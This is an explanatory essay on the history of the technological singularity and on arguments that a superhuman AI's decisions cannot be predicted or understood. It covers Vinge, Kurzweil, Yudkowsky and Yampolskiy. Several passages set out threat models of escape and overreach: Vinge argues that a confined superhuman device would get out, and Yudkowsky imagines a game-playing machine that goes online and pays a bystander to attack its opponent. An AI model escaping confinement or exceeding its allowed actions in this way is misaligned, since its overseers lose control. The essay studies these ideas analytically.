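# The Singularity and the Expectation That AI Decisions Will Exceed Human Understanding

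## What does "the singularity" mean, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds more intelligent than any human change the world so much that people's existing models of it fail. In most accounts the minds are computers, though some authors also include humans made smarter by technology. Mathematicians, novelists and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. It includes the expectation that people will be unable to predict the new minds' decisions or understand the reasons for them. Authors differ widely in how far they accept that expectation, and not all of them use "singularity" to mean the same event.

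"Singularity" came from mathematics. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) illustrates it with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Physicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinite density. Light cannot escape from the region around that centre, so an observer outside the region's edge, called the event horizon, cannot see what happens inside. Stephen Hawking, as quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that at such a singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

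The singularity metaphor can describe either rapidly accelerating technological change or a point beyond which people cannot foresee the future. Kurzweil mostly uses the first meaning. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the term its present sense, mostly used the second, and the belief that AI decisions will exceed human understanding comes from him.

### An obituary and a machine

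The earliest text that writers on the singularity usually cite is *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, who died in February 1957 and whose work ranged from set theory and quantum mechanics to electronic computing. Ulam recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on.

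Later writers have relied heavily on Ulam's one sentence, which mentions no machines, let alone machines smarter than people. It describes human affairs no longer continuing in their familiar form, but not people losing the ability to understand anything. Ulam did not write whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity", though Vinge and Kurzweil both credit von Neumann with it.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined it as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself. He concluded that this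 would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good only touched on the limits of human understanding. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together would partly explain its behaviour. He did not claim to know how later machines would work, because other machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Both remarks are asides in a paper mostly about brains and meaning, and his doubt was about the inner workings of later machines, not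 whether people could make sense of their decisions.

### Vinge makes it unknowable

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote novels. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put it into print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition they could no more see through than they can see into the centre of a black hole. After that, the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

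That piece made incomprehension the main idea, where earlier it had been an aside. Vinge described it partly as a problem for novelists. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. He said in 2001 that this was because, once machines matched people, the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, and whatever followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He thought von Neumann had also had unknowability in mind, though that goes beyond what Ulam's sentence supports. Vinge saw a difference in the cause, which he thought would be technology creating something smarter than a human, not fast progress alone.

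Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He defined the Singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intellect was its essence, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

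Vinge argued from the history of life that a greater intellect would put an end to foresight. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what-ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had already run into this problem and felt "an opaque wall across the future". He admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after such machines arrived.

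The analogy rests on speed, though, and elsewhere in the essay Vinge treated speed as less important. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, held that people could confine superhuman devices and safely examine and use their results. Vinge disagreed, and asked the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of your own time you would surely find a way out. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like this, which is human in kind but much faster. Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind, which he found hard to describe precisely. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking, "would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

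Weakly and strongly superhuman minds would be hard to understand for different reasons. A weakly superhuman mind running a million times faster than ours would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Nobody could keep up with that volume, but a human could have had each of the thoughts, and a person with the notes and enough patience could follow any stretch of them. Extra time would not help a person follow a strongly superhuman mind, just as it would not help a dog understand human ideas. Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity came from thinking about strong superhumanity. He thought its features would include minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech and selves that can split, copy and merge.

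Vinge's example of a dog's mind running faster shows that speed alone does not turn one kind of mind into another. It does not show that there can be a mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. Vinge assumed there can be, and his claim that people cannot foresee what follows the singularity depends on that assumption.

### The claim in two sentences

By 1998 "singularity" had so many meanings that the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify at least Vinge's. He did so on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would radically extend human life and abilities. In the messages collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge summarized his position by saying that creating superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less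 understandable than advances of the past".

This is milder than the *Omni* piece and than Vinge's remark to the writer Kevin Kelly, quoted by Elon University, that the event deserves its name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". "Less understandable" is a matter of degree. Vinge added that his two points did not settle what the world would be like afterwards, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He even ranked the scenarios by likelihood, so he did not think the future was completely unknowable. He ranked a very abrupt takeoff spread across many small devices as the most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

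Hanson gave up and concluded that, as far as he could tell, Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the dramatic opinions about timing and speed were extras Vinge would not defend. He was right about the extras, but his paraphrase leaves out the more interesting half of the claim, which is that humans won't be able to understand the changes, however big they are.

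Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, objected to the idea of a curtain. He argued that people who grow more intelligent as they approach the singularity also see further, so the supposed barrier recedes like a horizon. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. But he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human, and he doubted that a person's identity would survive it. He compared it to an embryo becoming a child. The child in a sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to describe this as the embryo moving on to better things.

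### Kurzweil lets people through

Lorrey's receding horizon is close to the position that Kurzweil made famous. In 2005 Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His account includes superhuman machines, but exponential growth drives the change, and the Singularity is the period when the growth curve looks nearly vertical. Kurzweil added that growth rates stay finite and that the curve has no mathematical break.

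Kurzweil expected machines to improve themselves in a cycle that "unaided" human intelligence could not follow. The questions and answers that accompany his book *The Singularity Is Near* define the Singularity as the point when technical progress becomes too fast for "unenhanced" people to keep up with. He expected most people to merge with the technology, and therefore to keep up. The book includes an imaginary conversation in which Molly, a woman of 2004, fears that her virtual assistant will leave her in the dark. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, assures her that she will be able to grasp what he is doing if she really wants to, though she would have to be enhanced first.

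Kurzweil also thought that people could say something about what lies beyond the singularity without any enhancement. He called looking past the event horizon "difficult, although not impossible". In *Epilogue*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that physicists reason about what a black hole contains although they have never been inside one, and that, on current thinking, the faint radiation that escapes from it carries coded information about the interior. When readers asked how he could forecast technology when nobody can say which project will succeed, he compared it to a gas. The path of one molecule cannot be predicted in practice, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. The comparison would help with forecasting broad trends, but not with predicting what a particular machine will decide on a particular day.

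In 2024 Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* kept the same structure but made the merger explicit. It defines the Singularity as the event in which people join their brains to AI and multiply their computing power millions of times. Kurzweil uses the metaphor because it captures people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift "with our current level of intelligence". He expects people to improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt as the shift happens, so the limit on understanding is real but lasts only for those who decline to merge with AI. The question Vinge put to Lorrey would also apply here, namely whether the enhanced minds that do the understanding are still the same people.

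### Three schools

By the 2000s, authors were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature. One is the point when technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what Good had in mind. Sandberg also noted that Vinge's own essay mixes several of the meanings. Most of the nine fall into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had already separated in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each group, Yudkowsky distinguished a fairly modest core claim from a strong one.

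| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from anything before | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
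| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims are compatible, because accelerating technology could produce a mind smarter than ours, that mind could improve itself, and the world could become very strange as a result. The strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is true, the forecaster is trying to predict what minds will do when nobody at a human level can predict it. If the strong explosion claim is true, the old curve no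 longer applies, because the engineers are now machines thinking at the speed of transistors, and progress will be much faster than the curve predicts.

The event horizon and intelligence explosion views also contradict each other, which is easier to miss because the same people often hold both. The strong explosion claim predicts the direction of events, their rough speed and where they stop. Anyone who believes that the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable cannot also know that those minds will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits, rather than, for instance, losing interest.

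Going by the *Omni* piece, Yudkowsky was right that the event horizon was the term's original meaning. It is less clear whether Vinge held the strong version. "Completely unknowable" is the strong claim, or comes close to it, but the two points from 1998 require only the core claim. The strong version also depends on a separate argument, about chess programs and what it takes to anticipate a better player, that Vinge's 1993 essay does not contain.

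### Four things that "beyond human comprehension" runs together

Much of the remaining confusion comes from the word "understand". Suppose a man with diabetes sees his doctor about burning pain in his feet, and the doctor prescribes duloxetine, which most people know as an antidepressant. That decision raises four questions, which can have different answers.

Prediction means saying in advance what the doctor will choose. The patient could not have done this, since he expected a painkiller. The receptionist knows no pharmacology but might well have guessed the choice after years of watching this doctor treat such patients. An explanation is an account of why someone made a decision. The doctor gives one by telling the patient that the drug strengthens the action of two chemical messengers, which seems to weaken pain signals on their way to the brain. The patient could also read this explanation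 in a leaflet, and it may be true or false.

The patient may nod politely at the explanation and go home without understanding it, or he may come to see why a drug for low mood could act on nerves in the feet. This understanding is called comprehension, and it comes in degrees. Even the doctor's is incomplete, because pharmacologists do not know exactly how duloxetine relieves pain. They do know that it works for many patients, because researchers have compared it with dummy pills in controlled trials, and the man can keep a diary to find out whether it works for him. Verification means establishing that a decision is correct, and here it was possible without anyone fully comprehending how the drug works.

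Some of the founding texts are about prediction and others are about comprehension. Good's "who am I to guess" expresses doubt about predicting the design of machines. Vinge's line in *Omni* about a world beyond our understanding concerns comprehension, as do his two points of 1998. The strong claim of the event horizon school is only about prediction. In Kurzweil's account, unenhanced people fail to comprehend events, mainly because events move too fast for them.

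Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, saw that it is possible to predict some of a being's behavior without understanding it. He and his colleagues discussed how insects understand nothing about human life but still anticipate the small part that concerns them. Butterflies steer clear of large animals, including some humans who would have tried to catch them, and ants, lice and cockroaches have done very well around people. These examples weaken the popular argument that humans would be helpless against superhuman minds because they would be like insects facing humans.

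It also doesn't take a superhuman mind to produce something that no one person fully understands. In the same debate, Damien Sullivan repeated the remark that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Ulam recorded von Neumann's complaint that no one person could any longer know more than a third of pure mathematics in any depth. Many ordinary minds produced the 747 and the body of mathematics, and other ordinary minds can check them piece by piece.

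Early writers mostly neglected verification. It was part of Drexler's proposal, which Vinge reported in 1993, that people would confine the superhuman device, examine its results, and use the ones that passed. Vinge replied that the device would get out. He may have been right, but he was objecting to the confinement and didn't address whether people could tell a good result from a bad one without following the thinking behind it.

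## Why would a smarter agent's decisions be unpredictable?

Vinge first ran into the limits of prediction as a young writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero, according to Mark Olson's review for a science-fiction society, is a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory whose intelligence a computer has raised to the human level. A human author can portray a chimpanzee as clever as a person without special trouble. Vinge never wrote the sequel, which he called the "important" story, about the first human to receive the same treatment.

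Vinge once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter appears in *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI for which Yudkowsky wrote a good deal. Vinge thought writers should keep supermen offstage, or write about them as children or in disguise, as Campbell had in one of his own stories. He noticed that they could also make the superman senile.

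The letter also affected how Vinge thought about the real future. He had extended a technology in a straightforward way and arrived at a character whose thoughts he could not write. He came to believe that people would be just as unable to predict history once such minds existed. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but that no dog could have.

Campbell did not always stick to his rule. In *The Abyss of Wonder*, Panshin recounts that when A. E. van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel told from the viewpoint of a member of a superior new species, Campbell's immediate reaction was that it couldn't be done. Campbell still published it, along with many other stories of superhuman intelligence, so Harris (2025), in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction*, cannot see why he turned Vinge down. One answer is that a writer can always state that a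 character is brilliant, but showing it is harder. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Intelligence*, surprisingly little science fiction gives a good idea of how a superior intelligence would work, and readers often have to take a character's intelligence on trust, as they do with van Vogt's supermen.

Yudkowsky turned the difficulty into a rule, which he named Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Authors can partly get around this by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, so a fast mind is easier to write than a deep one, as the novelist Larry Niven observed. They also choose the puzzle, introduce the tools for solving it in earlier chapters, and can make a plan work even if it only sounds clever. Someone forecasting a real machine's decisions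 may have the extra time, but does not choose the problems, and many plans that sound clever fail in reality.

### The Deep Blue argument

Vinge's Principle is the same rule for real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that you could work out, in any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
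2. You could then make that move yourself whenever the position came up in a game of your own.
3. You would therefore play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. You do not play chess as well as Deep Blue.
5. So there are positions in which you cannot work out its move.

This argument is valid, and it depends only on the link between foreseeing a move and being able to make it, not on a theory of how Deep Blue works or what intelligence is. The link holds in chess because choosing the move is the whole skill. It does not hold everywhere, since a tennis fan may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve.

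The argument applies to Deep Blue's programmers as much as to its opponents. By building something that played better than they did, the programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves. An AI that designs a more capable successor would likewise have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky described trying to guess Kasparov's next move. He could only guess the best move he could find himself, so he would have guessed the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. The rules of chess are public and the whole board is in view, but If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence*, a more recent version of the argument that uses the chess program Stockfish 17, points out that no player can work through all the consequences of those rules. A surprising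 move by a stronger player therefore teaches the weaker one something new about chess. The weaker player may be unable to predict the moves but still be quite sure who will win, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty.

### A proof about superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the argument from chess to decisions of every kind. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he set out to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. He distinguished this from the related claims that people could not explain or comprehend such a system's decisions.

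His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof is weak where it replaces "plays chess well" with "smart". Two players who always make the same moves are equally good at chess, because chess skill consists in the moves a player makes. It is less clear that two agents who always make the same decisions are equally intelligent. A pupil who copies every answer from the best student in the class gets the same marks, but that doesn't make the two equally smart. The proof works only if intelligence is defined so that making the same decisions is enough to be equally intelligent, and Yampolskiy does not give such a definition.

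He later came close to conceding this. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems about what AI cannot do or what people cannot do with it. They listed unpredictability as proved, but not rigorously, and added the query "definition of superhuman?" They also noted that the proof allows occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to use, and asked how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

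A second gap in the proof is that the contradiction arises only if someone can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person could predict its answers to sums, or that it will take the cheaper of two identical flights, without being as smart as the system. The proof therefore shows that each person would fail to predict at least some of its decisions, but not how many, or whether they would be the important ones. It also compares the system with a single person, so it does not cover a large team with its own computers.

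As practical evidence, Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would do at each turn, only that they would try to win. But the programmer of a mediocre chess program doesn't know its every move either. Yampolskiy also cites older results that do not depend on a program's intelligence. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine for every program whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them.

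Two equally intelligent agents can also be unpredictable to each other. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) studied perfectly rational players who meet repeatedly and do not know each other's payoffs. When one player acts on a prediction of what the other will do, the other sees the action and changes course, which makes the prediction wrong. Foster and Young showed that in some games such players can never learn to predict each other from what they observe.

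Even a less capable system can surprise people. Yudkowsky (2015) noted in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI that is worse than a human overall might search among possibilities that humans find hard to explore. Yampolskiy suggested estimating how surprising an agent will be from the difference in intelligence between it and the person predicting it. That estimate would be zero for Foster and Young's players. So experts' astonishment at a program's move is poor evidence that the program is smarter than they are, and its results are better evidence.

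### What the argument leaves open

Even in chess, a person can predict most of a stronger player's moves and still be a much weaker player. Some moves are obvious to any beginner, such as when a player in check has only one legal move. Suppose someone can predict 95 percent of Deep Blue's moves. Over a game of 40 moves, she should expect to be wrong about twice, and if her errors are independent, she will predict every move correctly in only about 13 percent of games. If she plays the moves she predicts, a single error could lose her the game.

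A smarter agent's decisions can also still be predicted statistically, as Yampolskiy accepts. In chess, White has 20 legal first moves, and a person who gives each a 5 percent chance has made an honest but useless forecast. Anyone who knows that strong players usually start with a central pawn can do better.

Another way to predict a program is to run a copy of it. Arbital's statement of the principle allows for this by specifying prediction "without machine aid". If nothing in the program is random, a copy given the same position and computing time will produce the same move. One reader of the article asked whether a person could also do Deep Blue's computations by hand. In principle a person could, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need over three years to reproduce one second of its work.

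The reader took this as a reason to doubt that Deep Blue is more intelligent than people. At the least, the person with the paper would predict the right move and might not understand why it was good. The method also works better for board games than for most other decisions, because to predict what a system will do in the world next month, the copy would need the information that the original will receive next month.

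The Deep Blue argument is only about what people can work out before the move. They may still be able to understand the move afterwards, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but they could quickly check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Similarly, a chess player who would never have found a checkmate in four moves can follow it once someone shows her the sequence.

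Checking a decision isn't always easier than finding it, though. A typical chess position offers a few dozen legal moves. If a player could reliably recognise the best one on sight, she could go through them all and play as well as Deep Blue. She can't play that well, so she can't always recognise the best move from the move alone. She also needs to see the moves that follow, or an explanation of what the move is for. The difference between finding and checking is greatest when there are too many options to go through, as with the possible proofs of a theorem.

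Finally, step 4 fails in a game simple enough for people to play perfectly. Yudkowsky's example is tic-tac-toe, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Such a person might not guess which of two equally good squares the machine will choose, but she would learn nothing from either choice. Vinge's Principle therefore applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play. The explainer *What is Vinge's principle* suggests checking whether people are still discovering better strategies, as they clearly are in chess, medicine and war.

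Yudkowsky adds that a player in even a simple game may not be limited to the moves in the rules. A tic-tac-toe machine might use its transistors as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Every game takes place in the real world, where nobody knows what perfect play would be.

### Strategies that people would not recognise

The punch surprises in a different way from a strong chess move. Deep Blue's opponent can list every legal move but misjudges which is best, while the tic-tac-toe player never considered the bystander at all. Yudkowsky uses "cognitive uncontainability" for the general condition in which people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do.

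An agent can be uncontainable in one domain but not in another. A novice facing a modern chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows that it will not knock the board over. Yudkowsky worries about an agent that is uncontainable in the real world. Even if someone guarding against it blocked every strategy she had thought of, it could still win with another.

In the strong form of this unpredictability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. She would understand why running cold river water over the surfaces inside might work, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not make sense to her unless someone ran the machine or explained it, because she doesn't know the facts about nature that make it a good idea.

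Vinge's Principle does not establish strong uncontainability. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by working out more of the consequences of chess rules he also knew. Strong uncontainability also requires that the agent know facts people don't, and that those facts make possible strategies people wouldn't expect to work. Whether this is true depends on how much people have yet to discover about the domain, as well as on how clever the agent is.

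Yampolskiy quotes two arguments from Arbital for the premise. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly known. Human psychology is the leading example, because it is very complicated and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the strategies of the 20th, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

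Two arguments count against strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains seem thoroughly known. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The second starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations in a universe so large and old. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, their absence would be even harder to explain, so it is weak evidence that some capabilities are out of reach for any agent. Taken together, the arguments on both sides suggest that strong uncontainability is plausible for persuasion or politics and much less so for basic chemistry.

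The historical argument is better than comparisons with dogs or insects because it doesn't require a new kind of mind. For the same reason, it doesn't support the claim that people could never understand a smarter agent's decisions. People in the 11th century lacked only the knowledge behind the air conditioner, which they could have learned. The householder in Yudkowsky's example fails to recognise the machine because nobody explains it or switches it on. If it were running, she could verify within minutes that it cooled the room, and with some lessons about how a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, she could understand why. For people to be unable to understand a decision even after a patient explanation, the agent would have to differ from them in more than knowledge, as Vinge assumed when he compared people with dogs. A demonstration helps only if people can tolerate the strategy failing.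 If they can make a decision only once, they would have to judge it from the explanation.

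## What could still be predicted about minds smarter than ours?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses a drive to the airport to show that someone can predict a result without predicting any of the steps towards it. A passenger in an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict any of the turns her friend will make, and still be sure that he will get them to the airport. If the friend lived on the other side of town, he would make completely different turns, but she would be just as confident.

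Most forecasts start from present conditions. To predict where Mars will be next year, an astronomer calculates the planets' motion forward from their current positions. A passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport can predict where she will end up without knowing where the drive begins, as long as she knows that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. If he secretly hopes she will stay another week, his skill as a driver won't get her to the airport. Similarly, people can use a machine's capability to predict where it will end up only if they also know what it is aiming for.

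### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable winner with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue.

Suppose an observer who knows little more than the rules of chess is playing against Deep Blue. It has 20 legal moves, and since she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each a 5 percent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the odds she has just given for Deep Blue, so it plays each of the 20 moves with a probability of 5 percent. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, so by her own odds, no single move could help her tell which one she was facing. Yet she expects Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to play badly enough to lose.

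Her odds reflect her ignorance about which moves are good. Deep Blue can calculate much of what she doesn't know, but RandomBlue picks its moves using her odds, so it blunders. A somewhat better player might still give a total of 10 percent in each position to moves that lose a piece, because she can't see that they do. RandomBlue would then make about four such moves in a 40-move game, and would have only a 1.5 percent chance of avoiding them all.

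Strictly speaking, the observer's beliefs are inconsistent. If she multiplied her odds for each move over a whole game, she would get the same probability for that game whichever program was playing, so she should expect the same winner. Arbital attributes the inconsistency to her lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to work out everything that follows from what she knows. If she knew Deep Blue's program and could run it in her head, she would assign 100 percent probability to its next move. RandomBlue would then make the same move and be just as strong.

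The two programs also differ in what a surprising move reveals. With a flat 5 percent on every move, no move is more surprising than another, so this needs a player with uneven odds. Say she notices that Deep Blue could give up a knight. She thinks there is a 2 percent chance that this sacrifice is the best move on the board, and a 98 percent chance that it simply loses the knight. She is sure that Deep Blue will play the sacrifice if it is best, and thinks that otherwise there is one chance in a thousand that it will play it by mistake. Together these give the sacrifice a probability of about 2.1 percent. If Deep Blue then plays it, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is sound:

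(0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.95

RandomBlue would sacrifice the knight 2.1 percent of the time whether or not the sacrifice was sound, so the chance that it is sound stays at 2 percent after she sees the move, and she should take the knight. She should worry if Deep Blue offers it, because, as Arbital explains, Deep Blue plays a move only when its search has rated that move above every alternative, including the one she thought best. When Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, that move is therefore probably better than she had realised.

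This reasoning depends heavily on how reliable the program is. If Deep Blue played unsound sacrifices one time in 20 instead of one in a thousand, the chance that this sacrifice was sound would be only 29 percent. Before people take an AI system's strange decision as a sign of insight, they need to know how often the system is wrong in similar cases.

*[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, contains an objection to this argument. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads, and coins are not intelligent. Unpredictable steps that lead to a predictable total are indeed not a sign of intelligence. But an observer can calculate the total from the odds for each toss alone. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads will fall between 450 and 550 more than 99 percent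 of the time. The odds for each chess move are not enough to predict who wins, because Deep Blue and RandomBlue have the same odds and opposite results. To predict Deep Blue's win, the observer must also know that its moves are aimed at winning.

### When nobody knows the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it to win at chess. People who meet a more capable system may not know its goal, but Arbital argues that they could still recognise some of what it is doing. Explorers who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Hard metal pipes would likewise suggest that something needed to keep its shape. Because energy and sturdy parts are useful for so many purposes, people can be more confident about the means an agent will use than about its goals.

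Arbital also suggests inferring an agent's goal from its results. If a short description fits the results of an agent's past actions, it may describe the agent's goal, and people can expect similar results in future. This works well for a program that has won its last hundred games. It is riskier when several goals would have led to the same results so far. For example, a driver on the road to the airport may be going to the petrol station next to it, and a passenger won't know until the driver turns off.

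### The debate of 1998

Most of the arguments for and against predicting superhuman minds came up in a debate that Hanson organised in 1998. His introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including Good. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list for two weeks in September. Vinge wrote that, until then, people had mostly doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind. Participants in the debate most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

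Finney argued that insects get by among humans without understanding them, and that this bears on what people could predict about posthumans, the enhanced or artificial minds that would follow ours. He first posted the argument in July and sent it again when the discussion opened. As Finney and colleagues record, he thought the usual comparison with insects proved nothing. Insects may not understand anything at all, so their failure to understand people can't show what happens when a creature that does understand things meets a more intelligent one. He proposed asking instead whether the model of the world built into an insect's instincts works as well on humans as on everything else. By that test, the butterflies that keep away from people do well enough, and Finney concluded that people might also draw simple, correct conclusions about posthumans, even if most posthuman thinking remained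 out of reach.

The butterfly's success has limits that Finney did not discuss. Its instinct to flee from large animals evolved over millions of years, and it works on humans because they resemble other animals that catch butterflies. The instinct does not protect it from insecticide. A crude model of a smarter party works as long as that party acts in familiar ways, and people would not have millions of years to adjust their model of a smarter mind.

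Hanson had a different objection to the comparison with animals. Vinge had written that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, while humans already have the language and general reasoning that such understanding requires. He expected people to be able to grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than their own, and saw no reason why any new concepts this required could not be explained to them.

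Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He said his intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible. In it, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition from vast unconscious processing. A person could perhaps follow such a mind's stated reasons, but not discover where its hunches came from.

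Hanson and Vinge took this differently, so it may not have been a retreat. Hanson wrote on the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he didn't mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge still liked the word. Vinge's replies suggest that he did partly mean it literally, though only as a hunch.

The further ahead people try to predict, the harder it gets. In an earlier exchange on the list, in July, Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, distinguished this ordinary difficulty from the much stronger claim that prediction fails beyond one special time. He thought the view ahead would fade gradually into a fog of possibilities. In that case, people would still have reason to make rough forecasts and improve them, but the effort would be pointless if nothing could be predicted past a certain time.

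### Bostrom and Nielsen make predictions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He called this a very strong claim, because it means that knowing anything about the world afterwards is impossible, not just that people don't know it yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

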